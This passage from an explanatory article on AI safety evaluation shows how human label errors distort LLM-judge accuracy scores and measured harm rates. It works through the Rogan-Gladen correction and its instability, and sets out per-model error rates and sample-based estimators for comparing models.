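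Barrios and Barrios warn that the argument covers only independent, symmetric swaps of whole pairs. Errors that depend on the model's risk score could enlarge the gap. In a small blinded check, one annotator saw danger in only 4 of 20 "offensive" situations that a benchmark labels unsafe. If the annotator is right, the other 16 pairs probably contain two safe scenes each, so these errors would not be swaps. Barrios and Barrios acknowledge that twenty items are far too few to estimate an error rate. They also repeated part of the analysis without that category, and the results for the two best models changed by 0.3 points or less. Any team that doubts the labels in one category can do the same.

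A few errors on particular items can change a result more than many random ones. Barrios and Barrios found that reversing the labels of 9 to 11 carefully chosen pairs was enough to make one component of the gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) counts how many of 600 labels would have to change to remove each of its differences between test conditions. One difference would disappear after 7 changes and another after 50. A benchmark team could calculate how many label changes would remove the difference between any two models' scores, then compare that with the number of errors it expects from its audit.

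### What errors do to the score of an LLM judge

When a team checks an LLM judge against human labels, it counts the judge as wrong wherever the two differ. If 5% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%. A judge that reproduces every human mistake scores 100%, although it is right only 95% of the time. A judge that scores 98% differs from the human labels on only 2% of the items, so it must repeat the human mistake on at least 3%.

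Label errors distort scores more when harm is rare. When 5% of outputs are harmful, annotators who are right 95% of the time give as many wrong "harmful" labels as correct ones, so a perfect judge appears to miss half of the harm. A team may then spend weeks adjusting a judge that has nothing wrong with it, and could train it to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

### Correcting a measured rate

If a team knows m and f, it can solve the equation for the measured harm rate and recover the true one:

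true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the earlier example, it changes a measured rate of 6.85% to (0.0685 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges, using sensitivity (1 − m) and specificity (1 − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method of choosing human-checked items that shortens the interval. The formula also works for human annotators if an expert audit supplies m and f.

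The correction is difficult to apply because the team has to estimate both error rates. Suppose an expert audits 100 safe outputs and finds 3 false alarms. The true f could be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%. A measured harm rate of 3.8% would then be corrected to 3.5% at the low end of that range and −6.6% at the high end. Auditing 3,000 safe outputs would still leave a margin of about 0.8 percentage points around a true harm rate of 1%. The correction is therefore more practical for a model with a harm rate of 20% than for one close to a strict threshold.

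This problem occurs in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For the film dataset MovieLens, the specificity estimate was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The human labellers could also see the judge's verdict, which probably made the judge's error rates look too low.

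Some researchers replace negative corrected rates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 of 94 items (3.2%), and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%. The arithmetic is reasonable because a share can't be negative, but a safety team that did the same could report a harm rate of zero for a model that had produced several harmful outputs. The team should at least report the interval too, calculated by resampling both the error rates and the measured rate, as that paper does.

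*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator, 1 − m − f, is small. If a judge misses 50% of harmful outputs and flags 40% of safe ones, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

Using one pair of error rates to correct several models' scores assumes that the rates are the same for every model. In the example of models X and Y, the average f is 2.5%. A team that used this average for both would correct X's harm rate to 3.9% and Y's to 2.1%, but the true rates are 2% and 4%. Applying the same correction to both models doesn't change their order, so it can't fix a ranking that unequal errors have reversed.

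The team could instead estimate m and f separately for each model, but each estimate would then use fewer audited items. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* corrected two test conditions separately, and the interval for the difference between them included zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method that doesn't need m and f. In its simplest form, people label a random sample of one model's outputs. The team then takes the harm rate from those labels, adds the judge's rate on all the outputs, and subtracts the judge's rate on the sample. Suppose people call 4% of 500 outputs harmful, while the judge flags 6% of those 500 and 6.9% of the full 10,000. The estimate is 4% + (6.9% − 6%) = 4.9%. The judge can make different mistakes on each model without biasing the result, but each model needs its own human-labelled sample. The method also assumes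 the human labels are correct, so if the annotators misread a rule, the corrected rate will be wrong too.
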